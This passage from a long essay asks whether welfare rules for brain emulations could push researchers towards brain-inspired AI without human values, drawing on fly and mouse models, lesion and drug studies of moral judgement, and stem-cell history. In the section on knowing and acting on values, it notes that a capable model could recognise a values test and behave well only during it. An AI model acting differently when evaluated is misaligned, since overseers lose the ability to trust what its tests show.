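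The most informative case is a model of how flies see motion. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. The researchers knew the wiring but not how quickly each type of neuron reacts or how strong each type of connection is. By assuming that all neurons of one type are alike, they reduced the unknowns to 734 numbers. They then trained the model on video clips until it could estimate how objects in a scene were moving, which is roughly what this part of a fly's brain does.

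The training used no recordings from real neurons, but the trained models' predictions matched the results of 26 earlier studies of fly neurons. For example, researchers knew whether each of 32 neuron types responds more to things getting brighter or to things getting darker, and the models' typical prediction was correct for all 32. The models also correctly predicted which neurons detect the direction of motion.

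Lappalainen and colleagues then tested models that lacked either the training or the detailed wiring. Models with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still got the preferences for light and dark right, but did badly on the direction of motion. Models that were trained with only a rough idea of the wiring (which types connect to which) predicted neural activity poorly. So training made the model more like a fly, provided it had the detailed wiring.

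The team trained 50 versions, which reached similar performance with different values for the 734 numbers. At most one set of values can match the fly exactly, so a builder who stopped training as soon as the model worked could not know which version, if any, matched it.

Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) relied less on wiring data and more on behavioural data in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*. They wanted to know how a male fly uses what he sees to chase and sing to a female. They bred groups of males, each with a different one of 23 types of visual neuron disabled, and recorded how each group courted. They then trained an artificial network with 23 units in the middle, one for each type. When they trained it on data from males with a disabled type, they switched off the matching unit, so each unit had to affect the network's behaviour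 as the real neurons affect the fly's.

The network predicted the males' movements and songs well. Although it was never given neural recordings, its units also responded somewhat like the real neurons, accounting for about 35% of the variation in their activity after a correction for noise. Networks trained on the same behaviour without the switching-off did worse. When the team used some real recordings to match the units to neurons more flexibly, the figure rose to about 65%. Everything on either side of the 23 units is ordinary machine learning, which Cowley and colleagues chose for accurate predictions rather than biological realism, so the network has little in common with a fly outside that fairly lifelike layer.

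Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded neurons in the visual cortex of several mice as they watched videos, and trained one large network to predict the activity. The network could also predict responses to kinds of images that were not in its training data, and it needed little extra data to work for a new mouse. Although it predicts the activity of individual neurons, its internal design does not copy the cortex's wiring, so by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition it is a simulation rather than an emulation.

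| Model | Taken from the animal | Supplied by training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain | Wiring and likely effect of each neuron | Nothing | 91% of 164 tested predictions held |
| Embodied fly | The same brain model, plus body shape | Control of the limbs | Walks, grooms and feeds, with no accuracy score |
| Worm brain in a fly body | A worm's wiring | Translation of worm signals into leg movements | Walks like a fly |
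| Fly motion vision | Detailed wiring | 734 properties of neurons and connections | Agrees with 26 earlier studies |
| Fly courtship | Behaviour of flies with disabled neurons | The whole network | Predicts courtship well and neurons moderately |
| Mouse visual cortex | Recordings of neural activity | The whole network | Predicts responses to new kinds of images |

Training improved performance in the five models that used it, and improved biological accuracy when facts about the animal narrowed the possible solutions. Training made the worm brain in a fly body walk even though it had the wrong wiring. TsviBT is therefore right that a model can start to work without becoming more faithful, but would be wrong to claim that this always happens.

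The fly vision result probably would not carry over to human values. Motion detection is an unusually easy case because researchers knew the wiring, could write down the task and could check the model's answers against decades of recordings. Nobody could write down a comparable task for compassion. The closest substitute would be to reward the model for acting compassionately, but that would leave it as free to depart from the biology as the model of a worm's brain that walked on six legs.

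### Who is paying, and why

Flourish, the company with the most money in this area, wants to cut the energy use of AI by more than a factor of ten and isn't attempting emulation. According to SiliconANGLE, it raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos and much of the rest from investment funds, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Its founders, the former Amazon executive Rob Williams and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon, say that a data-centre graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information. They also plan to release a model that keeps learning after its training ends.

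To find out how the brain manages this, Flourish is building its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes. The laboratory will study cortical columns, small repeating groups of neurons in the cortex. TsviBT quotes a Flourish neuroscientist as wanting to collect data at several scales to discover the brain's "core algorithm". Flourish expects a breakthrough within five years. According to TsviBT, another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and amount of money.

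Emulation gets much less money. The 2026 memo estimates worldwide funding specifically for whole brain emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. If the figure is $30 million, Flourish raised almost 17 years' worth at once. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, since Flourish will spend its money over several years. The field's boundaries are also vague. A government that funds a fly connectome may consider it ordinary neuroscience, although emulation researchers depend on it.

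Stanford University announced a third kind of project in November 2026. Its Digital Brain Project will collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and use it to train an AI model, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are paying for it, but Stanford won't say how much. The scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields from outside the head, and Zanichelli and colleagues point out that non-invasive methods cannot resolve single neurons. So although the article calls the goal a "digital twin" of the human brain, the model might predict a brain's large-scale activity very well and still be nothing like an emulation.

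None of these projects gives welfare rules as a reason for its choice of design. Flourish talks about energy and continuous learning. In April, before the funding round closed, Bloomberg Law's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) described the company's purpose as energy-efficient AI, so this explanation predates the announcement. Eon wants brain emulation so that people can "flourish in a world with superintelligence", and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* contrasts its approach with building AI. Zanichelli and colleagues list three common motives for emulation: understanding the brain, testing treatments faster, and creating AI with a human-like architecture that might be easier to align.

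This silence is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. No rule is in force, so companies have nothing to avoid, and a company worried about future rules would have little reason to tell a reporter. The survey's omission is even weaker evidence, because the survey deliberately leaves out ethics. The projects do show that the desire for cheaper AI is enough to motivate brain-inspired work.

### How much a rule could add

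Brain-inspired AI is already attracting money, so its growth after a welfare rule would not show that the rule had caused it. For example, spending on such AI might rise from $200 million to $400 million in the two years before a rule, and to $600 million in the two years after. Someone who compared only the last two figures would attribute the second increase to the rule, even though spending had grown by the same amount before it.

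Rising investment in companies like Flourish would be very weak evidence that the rule was causing substitution. Changes in the emulation projects themselves would be more informative. If the rule were causing substitution, some of these projects should shrink or change their designs soon after it passed, while similar projects in countries without the rule should carry on as before. New models might also cluster just below the level of fidelity the rule covered.

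Current budgets also set a rough upper limit on the effect. Suppose a rule ended all emulation research and its $30 million a year went to brain-inspired AI instead. If Flourish spends its $500 million evenly over the five years in which it hopes to make a breakthrough, it will spend $100 million a year, and the emulation money would add 30% to that. If Astera Neuro spends at the same rate, the increase would be 15% of their combined spending. A realistic rule would move only part of the money, and some of the people affected would do something else.

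The ceiling could be too low for two reasons. Emulation budgets may grow a great deal, since Schons expects a mouse emulation to cost about a billion dollars, and people may matter more than money. A company with new electron microscopes would like to hire someone who has spent ten years learning to slice, image and trace brain tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that no more than about 5,000 people work in emulation and all its neighbouring fields, so a rule that made a few dozen experts look for other jobs could help Flourish more than one would expect from their old budgets.

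### Whether brain research speeds up other AI

A switch to brain-inspired AI is dangerous only if AI developers can gain something useful from the brain. The record so far suggests that they have gained little. The 2026 memo reviews the major advances in deep learning to see whether neuroscience directly caused each one. Artificial neural networks began as a rough imitation of real ones. Convolutional networks are the strongest later example of influence from neuroscience, but even they detect patterns by reusing one set of connection strengths across the whole image, which the memo describes as biologically implausible.

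In some famous examples, neuroscience borrowed from AI instead. Temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from changes in its own predictions of reward, came from psychology and mathematics. Nearly a decade later, neuroscientists discovered that it resembles the way dopamine neurons behave. Neuroscience also borrowed from AI for the trained fly and mouse models, which all depend on methods that AI researchers developed for other purposes.

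The memo turns this record into an estimate. A generous count credits neuroscience with 20% of AI's breakthroughs over its whole history, but only about 5% over the past 15 years and almost none over the past five. The memo settles on 3% as an average, although it considers zero the single most likely value. It then assumes that $100 million of emulation funding would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives

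0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

So $100 million would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The memo's low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days.

These numbers are uncertain because they come from an appendix that the author describes as mostly written by Claude, and because the memo gives several figures for spending on neuroscience, from $0.5 billion to $4 billion a year. Using the lowest figure would raise the estimate to about 2.2 days, and using the highest would lower it to about 0.3. The memo also includes a scenario in which ordinary AI research gets stuck and needs one big idea from the brain. If each decade had a 20% chance of such a discovery, and the discovery saved five years, neuroscience would contribute 10% of progress instead of 3%, and the estimate would be about 2.6 days. For a grant of $100 million, the conclusion holds under most reasonable changes to its inputs.

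The estimate is less reassuring about emulation as a whole. Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars, and at $30 billion the same formula gives about 230 days. The formula probably shouldn't be applied to a sum that large, but it shows that one grant could have a negligible effect even if a successful project had a significant one.

The formula also treats a dollar of emulation research like an average dollar of neuroscience. TsviBT, who attributes the small spillover so far to neuroscience's limited progress, would object. TsviBT thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon, but a project close to emulating a person would have decoded far more of the brain than anyone has so far.

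This answer is coherent but hard to test, because any failure to find spillover can count as a sign that neuroscience hasn't advanced far enough. The fly models support it a little, since nobody could have run a whole fly brain from its wiring before 2024, and by late 2026 hobbyists were doing it for fun. But the fly models don't support the further claim that such models make AI more capable. The fly vision model learned to estimate motion, but researchers used that ability to study flies, and none of the results described here gave AI developers a better method.

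Flourish may provide a fairer test than history can. It has money, AI expertise and a direct financial interest in finding an algorithm in the brain that works better than today's methods. If it succeeds by about 2031, TsviBT's explanation will look much stronger. If Flourish and Astera Neuro spend about a billion dollars and find nothing that AI companies want, it will be harder to believe that the brain has many capabilities AI developers could easily copy, although supporters of that claim could still argue that the two stopped too soon.

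Success at Flourish would also weaken the case against emulation, as TsviBT concedes. If a company had already worked out the brain's dangerous algorithms but had not yet used them to build a powerful AI, an emulation project would reveal little that was new, and it might be worth racing to finish a human emulation before that AI was built. In that situation, a welfare rule that slowed emulation could do serious harm even if no researcher switched to brain-inspired AI because of it.

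## Evidence on whether simplified brain models lose human values

The last step in the hypothesis is that a simplified model could keep most of a brain's useful abilities but lose its values. Eth's J-curve depends on a similar assumption. Nobody can test this directly because there is no human emulation to simplify. The closest evidence comes from people with brain damage, drugs that alter brain chemistry, and AI models that imitate human choices.

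### Brain damage that spares intelligence

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is an area on the lower inner side of the frontal lobes. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) describes a patient called EVR, a responsible man who lost part of it on both sides during tumour surgery at 35. Afterwards he scored normally or better on virtually every standard test of language, intelligence and attention. But he lost his job because he was unreliable, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business and ended up living with his parents. The researchers who first described him called the change "acquired sociopathy".

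*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young et al., 2007) compared six patients who had this damage with 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The six patients' IQs ranged from 84 to 143. Everyone read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would take a proposed action.

| Type of scenario | Number | Example | Patients' answers |
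|---|---|---|---|
| Not moral | 18 | | Much like everyone else's |
| Moral, with indirect harm | 11 | Turn a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one | Much like everyone else's |
| Direct harm, easy to judge | 8 | Abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | All refused, like nearly everyone else |
| Direct harm, hard to judge | 13 | Smother a baby to save a number of people | More willing than both other groups in all 13 |

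In the hard scenarios, the patients' odds of agreeing to the harm were 4.7 times those of healthy people. If 40% of healthy people would agree to a particular harm, that ratio implies about 76% of the patients would. With only six patients, the true ratio could be much higher or lower.

These answers don't by themselves show bad values, since many thoughtful people also think it is right to sacrifice one person to save several. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* explains that someone can reach this conclusion by overriding a strong emotional response or by having a weak one. The patients probably had a weak emotional response. A clinician who didn't know the study's hypotheses rated their empathy, embarrassment and guilt from interviews and relatives' reports, and found all three severely impaired in five of the six patients.

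Damage elsewhere can have the opposite effect. In *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) found that five people with damage to part of the amygdala, a brain structure important for emotion, refused to sacrifice one person even to save thousands. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found a similar shift in people with damage to the hippocampus, which the brain needs for memory. A simplified copy of a person might therefore become colder or more rigid, depending on what its makers left out.

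Damage in infancy seems to be worse. In 1999 neurologists at the University of Iowa described two young adults with early damage to the prefrontal cortex. One was run over by a vehicle at 15 months, and the other had a tumour removed at three months. Both scored normally on tests of general intelligence but did badly on a planning puzzle. Their parents were educated and attentive, and their siblings behaved normally. But both patients stole, lied, attacked people and neglected their own children, and showed no remorse. When they reasoned about moral dilemmas, they thought mostly about avoiding punishment, as a ten-year-old might.

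The same neurologists had studied more than 25 people whose damage came in adulthood. They generally didn't steal or attack anyone, and they could still state the moral rules they had learned before their injuries. A later Iowa study found that people with early damage were more willing than others to approve of selfish acts that broke rules or hurt someone, while people with adult damage rejected such acts as healthy people did. One patient with early damage thought it would be fine to harm an annoying boss, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*.

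### From damaged brains to simplified models

Some of this evidence would apply almost directly to emulations. If engineers faithfully emulated an adult's brain and then deleted the vmPFC, the emulation should behave much like EVR.

A network that borrowed only the brain's wiring and learned everything else through training would be more like the two Iowa patients, because it would have to learn right from wrong without the missing emotional circuits. If that comparison is sound, a model built without those circuits from the start would be more dangerous than a finished copy that lost them later. But the comparison rests on a few unusual patients, and software doesn't learn the way a child does.

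Lesion studies are least informative about the simplifications that laboratories are most likely to make. An injury destroys one region and leaves the others intact. A modeller who simplifies every neuron or deletes the weakest half of the synapses changes the whole brain a little, and no patient has an injury like that. These changes could be harmless or they could affect everything, and lesion studies can't show which.

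Lesion evidence is also hard to interpret. Schneider and Koenigs point out that the vmPFC has no agreed borders and that head injuries usually damage tissue elsewhere too. A slow-growing tumour gives the brain time to reorganise, which could hide the region's normal role. A frozen emulation couldn't reorganise, so the same loss might impair it more than it impairs a living patient.

The clinical cases also give less support to the claim about capability than the IQ scores suggest. EVR did well on intelligence tests but couldn't keep a job. In a well-known card game, healthy people gradually learn to avoid decks that lose money in the long run, but patients with vmPFC damage keep choosing them. One explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that people avoid bad options partly because the vmPFC triggers a faint bodily unease when they think about them. If so, losing that response makes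 people worse at financial decisions as well as less considerate of others.

A company that wanted an autonomous worker would quickly notice the model's poor financial decisions. It could then train the model to make better ones and do nothing about its lack of compassion. TsviBT worries about this kind of gap-filling, which could make a clumsy model competent while leaving it without human values.

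### Drugs that change concern for others

Modellers could also keep every brain region but leave out the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, which most current brain models omit. Drug studies give some idea of what these chemicals contribute to moral behaviour.

In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave 24 healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that boosts the effect of serotonin. The volunteers also took a placebo and a drug that acts on a different chemical, without knowing which was which (NEJM Clinician). Siegel and Crockett (2013) explain in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* that citalopram made people less willing to endorse harming one person to save many, but only when the harm was direct and emotionally vivid. Nearly all of the effect came from volunteers who had scored high on empathy. Simplifying serotonin in a brain model could therefore change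 a copy of one person much more than a copy of another.

Siegel and Crockett discuss the possibility that serotonin strengthens a reflex to hold back from anything unpleasant, in which case the volunteers may not have become more compassionate. Other researchers had found that people in a bad mood tended to answer "no" whether they were asked if harming one person was permissible or if refraining was.

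A second experiment dealt with this problem by using real money and real electric shocks. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, asked each volunteer to make 172 choices between earning more money and sparing someone pain. The shocks would go to either the volunteer or an anonymous stranger, and the researchers carried out one of the choices at the end. In some trials pressing a key increased the shocks and in others it reduced them, so the researchers could separate a dislike of causing pain from a reluctance to act.

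They summarised each person's choices with a number κ (kappa), for aversion to harm. Leaving out an adjustment for how much people hate losses, the value of switching to an option with Δm more money and Δs more shocks is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Someone with κ = 0 would accept any number of shocks for a little more money. The closer κ is to 1, the more money the person would give up to prevent a single shock. Each volunteer had one κ for shocks to themselves and another for shocks to the stranger.

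Among the 89 volunteers in the serotonin study, those on a placebo acted as though avoiding a shock to themselves was worth 35 pence and avoiding one to the stranger was worth 44 pence. For those on citalopram, the figures were 60 and 73 pence. Citalopram didn't change their pain thresholds. In a separate group of 86, levodopa, which raises dopamine, removed the usual tendency to care more about sparing the stranger than oneself, and people on it gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the experiment.

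A single dose of a common drug can thus change how much people will pay to avoid hurting someone. This supports the concern in the 2026 memo that an emulation with slightly wrong chemistry could sound like the original person but make different choices. It doesn't show what would happen if a modeller left serotonin out completely, and no one can test that by removing all the serotonin from a living person. Siegel and Crockett do cite experiments in which modestly lowering people's serotonin made them cooperate less and reject unfair offers more often.

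### Innate drives and learned values

Byrnes has a more general theory of which parts of the brain matter for values, which distinguishes the cortex from a Steering Subsystem that contains innate drives. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* groups the cortex with the hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and other regions in a "Learning Subsystem", which makes up more than 90% of the brain and starts life with no knowledge. The Steering Subsystem is basically the hypothalamus and brainstem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic account of the theory, compares the cortex at birth to an untrained neural network that could learn to drive a car or produce language.

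In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes argues that drives in the Steering Subsystem underlie compassion, friendship and the sense of justice. They also underlie spite, so even a perfect copy of them would include some unwelcome motives. The hard part is explaining how a fixed circuit in the brainstem could respond to a friend's grief when everything the brain knows about friends is learned, which Byrnes calls a symbol grounding problem. This is also a problem for modellers. If they kept the innate circuits but replaced the cortex with an ordinary neural network, the circuits might no longer receive signals they could respond to, and the drives would have no useful effect.

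The lesion studies don't test this theory directly. The vmPFC is part of the cortex, so the patients had lost part of the learning system but still had their hypothalamus and brainstem. Koenigs and colleagues note that the vmPFC sends signals to the brainstem areas that produce the bodily side of emotion. The injury may therefore have cut a connection between what the patients knew about other people and the drives that would have made them care. The patients' behaviour is also consistent with the cortex storing the values itself.

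Some scientists give learning a much larger role. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that babies learn empathy from the people around them rather than being born with it. On her account, a baby who cries and sees a parent make a sad face learns to connect the expression with the feeling, and later feels something similar when another person looks sad. One reader of Byrnes's series similarly suggested that a child might be able to learn fear of strangers without a special circuit for it.

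If Heyes is right, a model without the innate social drives might still acquire empathy if its makers raised it the right way. But in Heyes's account, a baby learns to connect someone else's sad face with its own distress, so a model that had no distress would have nothing to connect the face with. Both theories make empathy depend on a capacity to feel bad, though they disagree about where empathy comes from.

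### Suffering and conscience

This dependence is a problem for anyone who wants to prevent suffering by leaving circuits out. At a 2025 workshop of the US National Academies, the psychologist Claus Lamm noted that researchers tend to define empathy as feeling another person's emotional state. By that definition, a system that can't feel distress can't empathise with anyone in distress. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes likewise describes a single innate reward system that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and that also includes the social drives.

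Patients with vmPFC damage provide some evidence of the overlap. Schneider and Koenigs review studies of Vietnam War veterans with penetrating head injuries. Those with vmPFC damage had lower rates of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder than veterans with other brain injuries or none. They reported ordinary levels of fatigue and poor sleep but much less sadness, guilt and worthlessness. In other studies, people with vmPFC damage shared less money with strangers and were less likely to repay a stranger's trust.

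Guilt is the clearest example of the conflict. It is unpleasant, and in severe depression it can be terrible, but it also stops people from repeating things they shouldn't have done. A designer who treated guilt purely as suffering would have a good reason to remove it, but doing so would also remove part of the model's conscience.

Removing the vmPFC might not prevent suffering. According to Schneider and Koenigs, one study found more negative feeling overall in patients with vmPFC damage, and another found that such patients felt normal regret after losing a gamble. Many of these patients are also irritable and easily frustrated. A model without this region could be both unhappy and inconsiderate.

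Removing physical pain alone looks much safer. A few people are born unable to feel pain, and in 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested 12 of them. They recognised pain in other people's faces about as well as anyone else. They tended to underestimate pain when they saw an injury without the victim's face or voice, but the more empathetic among them rated the pain higher. They still had their other emotions, which seem to have been enough for them to understand that others were hurting.

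The shock experiments also suggest that feeling pain and objecting to it are partly separate, since citalopram changed how much people would pay to avoid shocks without changing their pain thresholds. But the drug raised the amount they would pay by similar proportions whether the shock was for themselves or a stranger, so people may use some of the same brain processes to judge both kinds of harm. If a designer weakened those processes so that a model no longer minded its own injuries, the model might also mind other people's injuries less. Levodopa changed how people weighed shocks to themselves against shocks to a stranger, so the two judgements aren't identical, and a precise enough intervention might alter only one.

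The wording of a welfare rule therefore matters a great deal for preserving human values. A rule against physical pain would give builders a reason to block pain signals, as with the virtual painkillers Sandberg suggested, which would probably do little harm to those values. A rule against every unpleasant experience would give them a reason to remove guilt, grief and sympathy too. Regulators could instead limit how intense distress becomes or how long it lasts. A builder could then keep a brief pang of guilt and still comply, though someone would need a way to measure it.

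### Models that imitate human behaviour

A developer might try to avoid the problem by copying people's behavior rather than the brain circuits that produce it. Centaur is the best-known general attempt. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented it in 2025 as a model that could predict human choices in almost any psychology experiment described in words. They built it by further training Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices.

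Centaur predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than the original Llama did, and in nearly every experiment it also beat the specialised models that psychologists had designed for the task. It still predicted people well when the researchers put a familiar task into a new story, changed the task's structure, or gave it a type of reasoning problem it hadn't been trained on.

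Critics soon found situations in which the model behaved nothing like a person. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave it a short-term memory test, and it repeated as many as 256 digits, while people can usually repeat about seven. It had learned to predict choices in the experiments it was trained on without acquiring the human memory limit that explains many of those choices.

A test by Sarah Schröder and colleagues is more relevant to values. They took short moral scenarios that people had already rated and changed a few words to give them a very different meaning. In one, a person who cuts off a village elder's beard "to shame him" instead does it "to shave him". Human ratings changed considerably, while ratings from several language models, including Centaur, changed much less. A model that agrees with people about familiar cases can apparently miss what made those cases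 right or wrong.

This is only moderate evidence against imitation. Centaur was trained mostly on small laboratory decisions, such as which of two gambles to take, and its makers never intended it to apply anyone's morals to new situations. A network trained on years of one person's decisions might do better. Even so, the results add to the doubts about distilling a human emulation into a model that needs less compute. The copy could match the person on every training case and still diverge on a case that differed by one important word. The biological models offer a partial remedy. Cowley and colleagues' fly network became more lifelike when it was trained on data from real flies with disabled neurons, but researchers can't disable neurons in thousands of people to make a model's compassion more lifelike.

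### Knowing values and acting on them

Centaur began as a language model, and the best objection to the fourth link is that language models learn a great deal about human morality from text. If a simplified brain model lacked compassion, its makers could train it on the same text and reward it for behaving well, which might replace what the simplification had removed. Some of the clinical evidence lends some support to this idea. People with vmPFC damage have trouble recognising emotions in faces partly because they look at the eyes less, and Schneider and Koenigs report that these patients improve when someone tells them where to look.

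But it is possible to know what is right without caring about it. A system represents a value if it can predict or explain what the value requires. It is moved by the value if it gives up something else it wants for the value's sake. Patients whose vmPFC was damaged in adulthood can often represent values without being reliably moved by them. They know the rules and can talk sensibly about social problems in a laboratory, but they often behave very differently outside it.

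Crockett's shock experiment suggests a way to test a model for the second property. The tester could give the model a goal, such as earning money, and measure how much of it the model gives up to avoid harming a stranger. A model with κ near zero might write well against cruelty but still choose the shocks every time. The test would have to disguise its purpose, because a capable model could recognise it and behave well only during the test.

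The test would also need difficult cases. The patients in Koenigs and colleagues' study gave ordinary answers to all eight easy questions about direct harm, and their answers differed only when saving more people required a horrible act. A regulator would learn very little from asking a simplified model whether it would abandon a baby for convenience.

This evidence does not show that a machine needs human feelings to behave well. Training can guide a language model's behaviour in practice: models trained to refuse harmful requests often do so, even when that leaves the user's task unfinished. Neither loving parents nor treatment programmes changed the behaviour of the two Iowa patients with early brain damage, which suggests that good teaching can fail if the learner lacks the right circuits. But a developer can adjust every connection in a network directly, over millions of examples, which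 no parent can do with a child.

The objection makes the J-curve harder to defend, because a deep dip in the middle requires training to give good values to language models but fail to give them to brain-inspired models. If training works on language models, it would presumably work on brain-inspired ones too, and the dip would be shallow. If it doesn't work on language models, de novo AI is also unsafe, and the left end of the curve should be much lower.

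There is one fairly good reason to think a simplified brain model might lose human values. Developers usually fix a language model's connections before releasing it, so the values it learned in training stay roughly the same. A system that learned continuously, as the cortex does and as Flourish hopes its models will, could keep changing for years after its makers had finished testing it. People also keep learning all their lives, but on Byrnes's theory their innate drives keep pulling them back towards caring about one another. A brain-inspired model without those drives would have only its original training to keep its values from changing.

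## How researchers in other fields redesigned their work around moral and safety rules

No laboratory has yet faced a welfare rule for brain emulations, but stem-cell scientists, embryologists, fish researchers and makers of till receipts have all worked under rules they could avoid by changing their materials. Some of the new materials solved the original problem, but others had much the same one.

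### Stem cells without embryos

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but scientists usually have to destroy a days-old embryo to get them, which many people think is wrong. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding to cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory) that already existed. Scientists could still make new lines with private or state money. The restriction depended on when a line was made, so the government might fund work on one line and refuse to fund the same work on a nearly identical one.

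The easiest response was to use the approved stem cell lines. Several studies attributed scientists' heavy use of a few lines, mainly H1 and H9, to the policy, but Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, dispute that explanation. They also reject the claim that American research fell behind, because they found that the US contribution stayed high throughout the decade. Löser, Schirm and colleagues (2010), in *Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines and Their Use in International Research*, analysed nearly 1,000 papers from the years up to 2008, so the field as a whole was not dying out.

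A more inventive response was altered nuclear transfer. In ordinary nuclear transfer, the technique behind cloning, a scientist replaces an egg's nucleus with one from a body cell, and the egg starts to develop as an embryo. In the altered version, the scientist first disables a gene that the embryo would need later. The egg still divides for a few days and yields stem cells, but it can't develop further. Supporters hoped that opponents of embryo research would not count the result as an embryo.

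In mice, Alexander Meissner and Rudolf Jaenisch silenced *Cdx2*, a gene that an embryo needs to form the tissue that becomes the placenta, and obtained stem cells. *Human embryonic stem cells*, a review of the field, calls their experiment a proof of principle. But no experiment could show whether they had made a new kind of object or an embryo with a fatal defect.

According to the same review, the method should be acceptable to people who believe that life begins when an embryo implants in the womb. But the review adds that these people don't need the method, because an embryo in a dish can't grow into a baby, with or without altered genes. Someone who believes that life begins at fertilisation might find the altered version worse, since the scientist has created an embryo and deliberately crippled it. Similarly, freezing an emulation's connections so that it no longer met a legal definition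 might satisfy a lawyer, but it would probably not persuade anyone worried about the emulation's feelings.

Reprogramming soon offered a much better way around the problem, because it needs neither an egg nor an embryo. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka at Kyoto University added a few genes to ordinary mouse cells and turned them into cells much like embryonic stem cells. They did the same with adult human cells in 2007. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Publications on Pluripotent Stem Cell Research* attributes a rapid rise in papers after 2007 to reprogramming and a few related breakthroughs. Research on stem cells from nuclear transfer declined by comparison, according to *Derivation of Embryonic Stem Cells from an Endangered Cattle Breed*, a 2026 study that still found a use for the older method.

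It is harder to tell whether reprogrammed cells replaced embryonic ones. More papers about one kind of cell don't imply fewer about the other, and scientists had good reason to use both, since embryonic cells were the obvious standard for judging how well reprogramming had worked. Distinguishing replacement from joint use would require counting the papers that used both kinds or following individual laboratories over time.

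Clinical studies provide clearer evidence. *History and current status of clinical studies using human pluripotent stem cells* (Kobold, Bultjer and colleagues, 2023) reports a switch from embryonic to reprogrammed cells since 2018. President Obama had lifted the funding restriction in 2009, so the switch can't be a direct response to it. Most of the studies use cells from other people, so the switch also doesn't seem to be mainly about making treatments from a patient's own cells, the best-known medical attraction of reprogramming.

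The American policy doesn't deserve much direct credit for the discovery either, because it did not apply to a laboratory in Kyoto. Moral objections to embryo research may still have made the discovery more attractive, in Japan and elsewhere. Lewandowski and Kurpisz (2016), in *Techniques of Human Embryonic Stem Cell and Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell Derivation*, say that technical as well as ethical difficulties had held back the medical use of embryonic cells and nuclear transfer. A laboratory could therefore have had several reasons to switch cell types, and few laboratories would have recorded which one was decisive.

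Reprogrammed cells could still become many types of tissue, and making them didn't require destroying embryos, which no scientist had wanted for its own sake. But the process often left cells incompletely reprogrammed, and the viruses that carried the added genes could raise the risk of tumours. Scientists had good reason to notice these new faults because their experiments and treatments depended on the cells, and they have since developed safer methods. Medical benefits came more slowly. In 2020 Deinsberger, Reisinger and Weber, in *Global trends in clinical trials involving pluripotent stem cells*, identified 131 clinical trials using embryonic or reprogrammed stem cells, but none had yet produced a routine treatment.

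### Embryo models and the missing tissues

Both kinds of stem cell later allowed scientists to make models of embryos. A mass of stem cells can organise itself into a structure that looks and develops somewhat like an early embryo. Scientists can make these models in far larger numbers than they could obtain donated embryos, and use them to study why pregnancies fail.

Research on real embryos has long had a 14-day limit, which is law in several countries. The primitive streak, a band of cells from which the body plan begins to form, appears at about that age. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines influence laboratories, funders and journals around the world, withdrew its endorsement of the limit in May 2021, according to *Comparison of the 2021 International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) guidelines*. In any case, the limit was hard to apply to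 embryo models, because they have no date of fertilisation from which to count and some skip the first stages of development.

The society's 2021 guidelines instead classified models by the tissues they contained. A real embryo has cells that form the body and cells that support it, including the trophoblast, which helps form the placenta, and the hypoblast, which contributes to the yolk sac. The guidelines called a model "integrated" if it had the body-forming cells and all the supporting tissues. The society reasoned that such a model might one day resemble an intact embryo in the womb, and perhaps even implant there. Scientists therefore needed a specialist committee's approval to make an integrated model, but usually only had to report a non-integrated one.

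This distinction lasted four years. When the society drew it up, the only human model that counted as integrated was the blastoid, which imitates an embryo about to implant. Scientists then learned to make models that went straight to later stages. *Stem cell-based embryo models* (Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues, 2025) says that some of these develop an organised amnion, yolk sac and primitive streak, and that future versions might form the beginnings of a heart or brain. Some mouse models already have. Models can also become this organised without trophoblast, so an advanced model could count as non-integrated and avoid full review.

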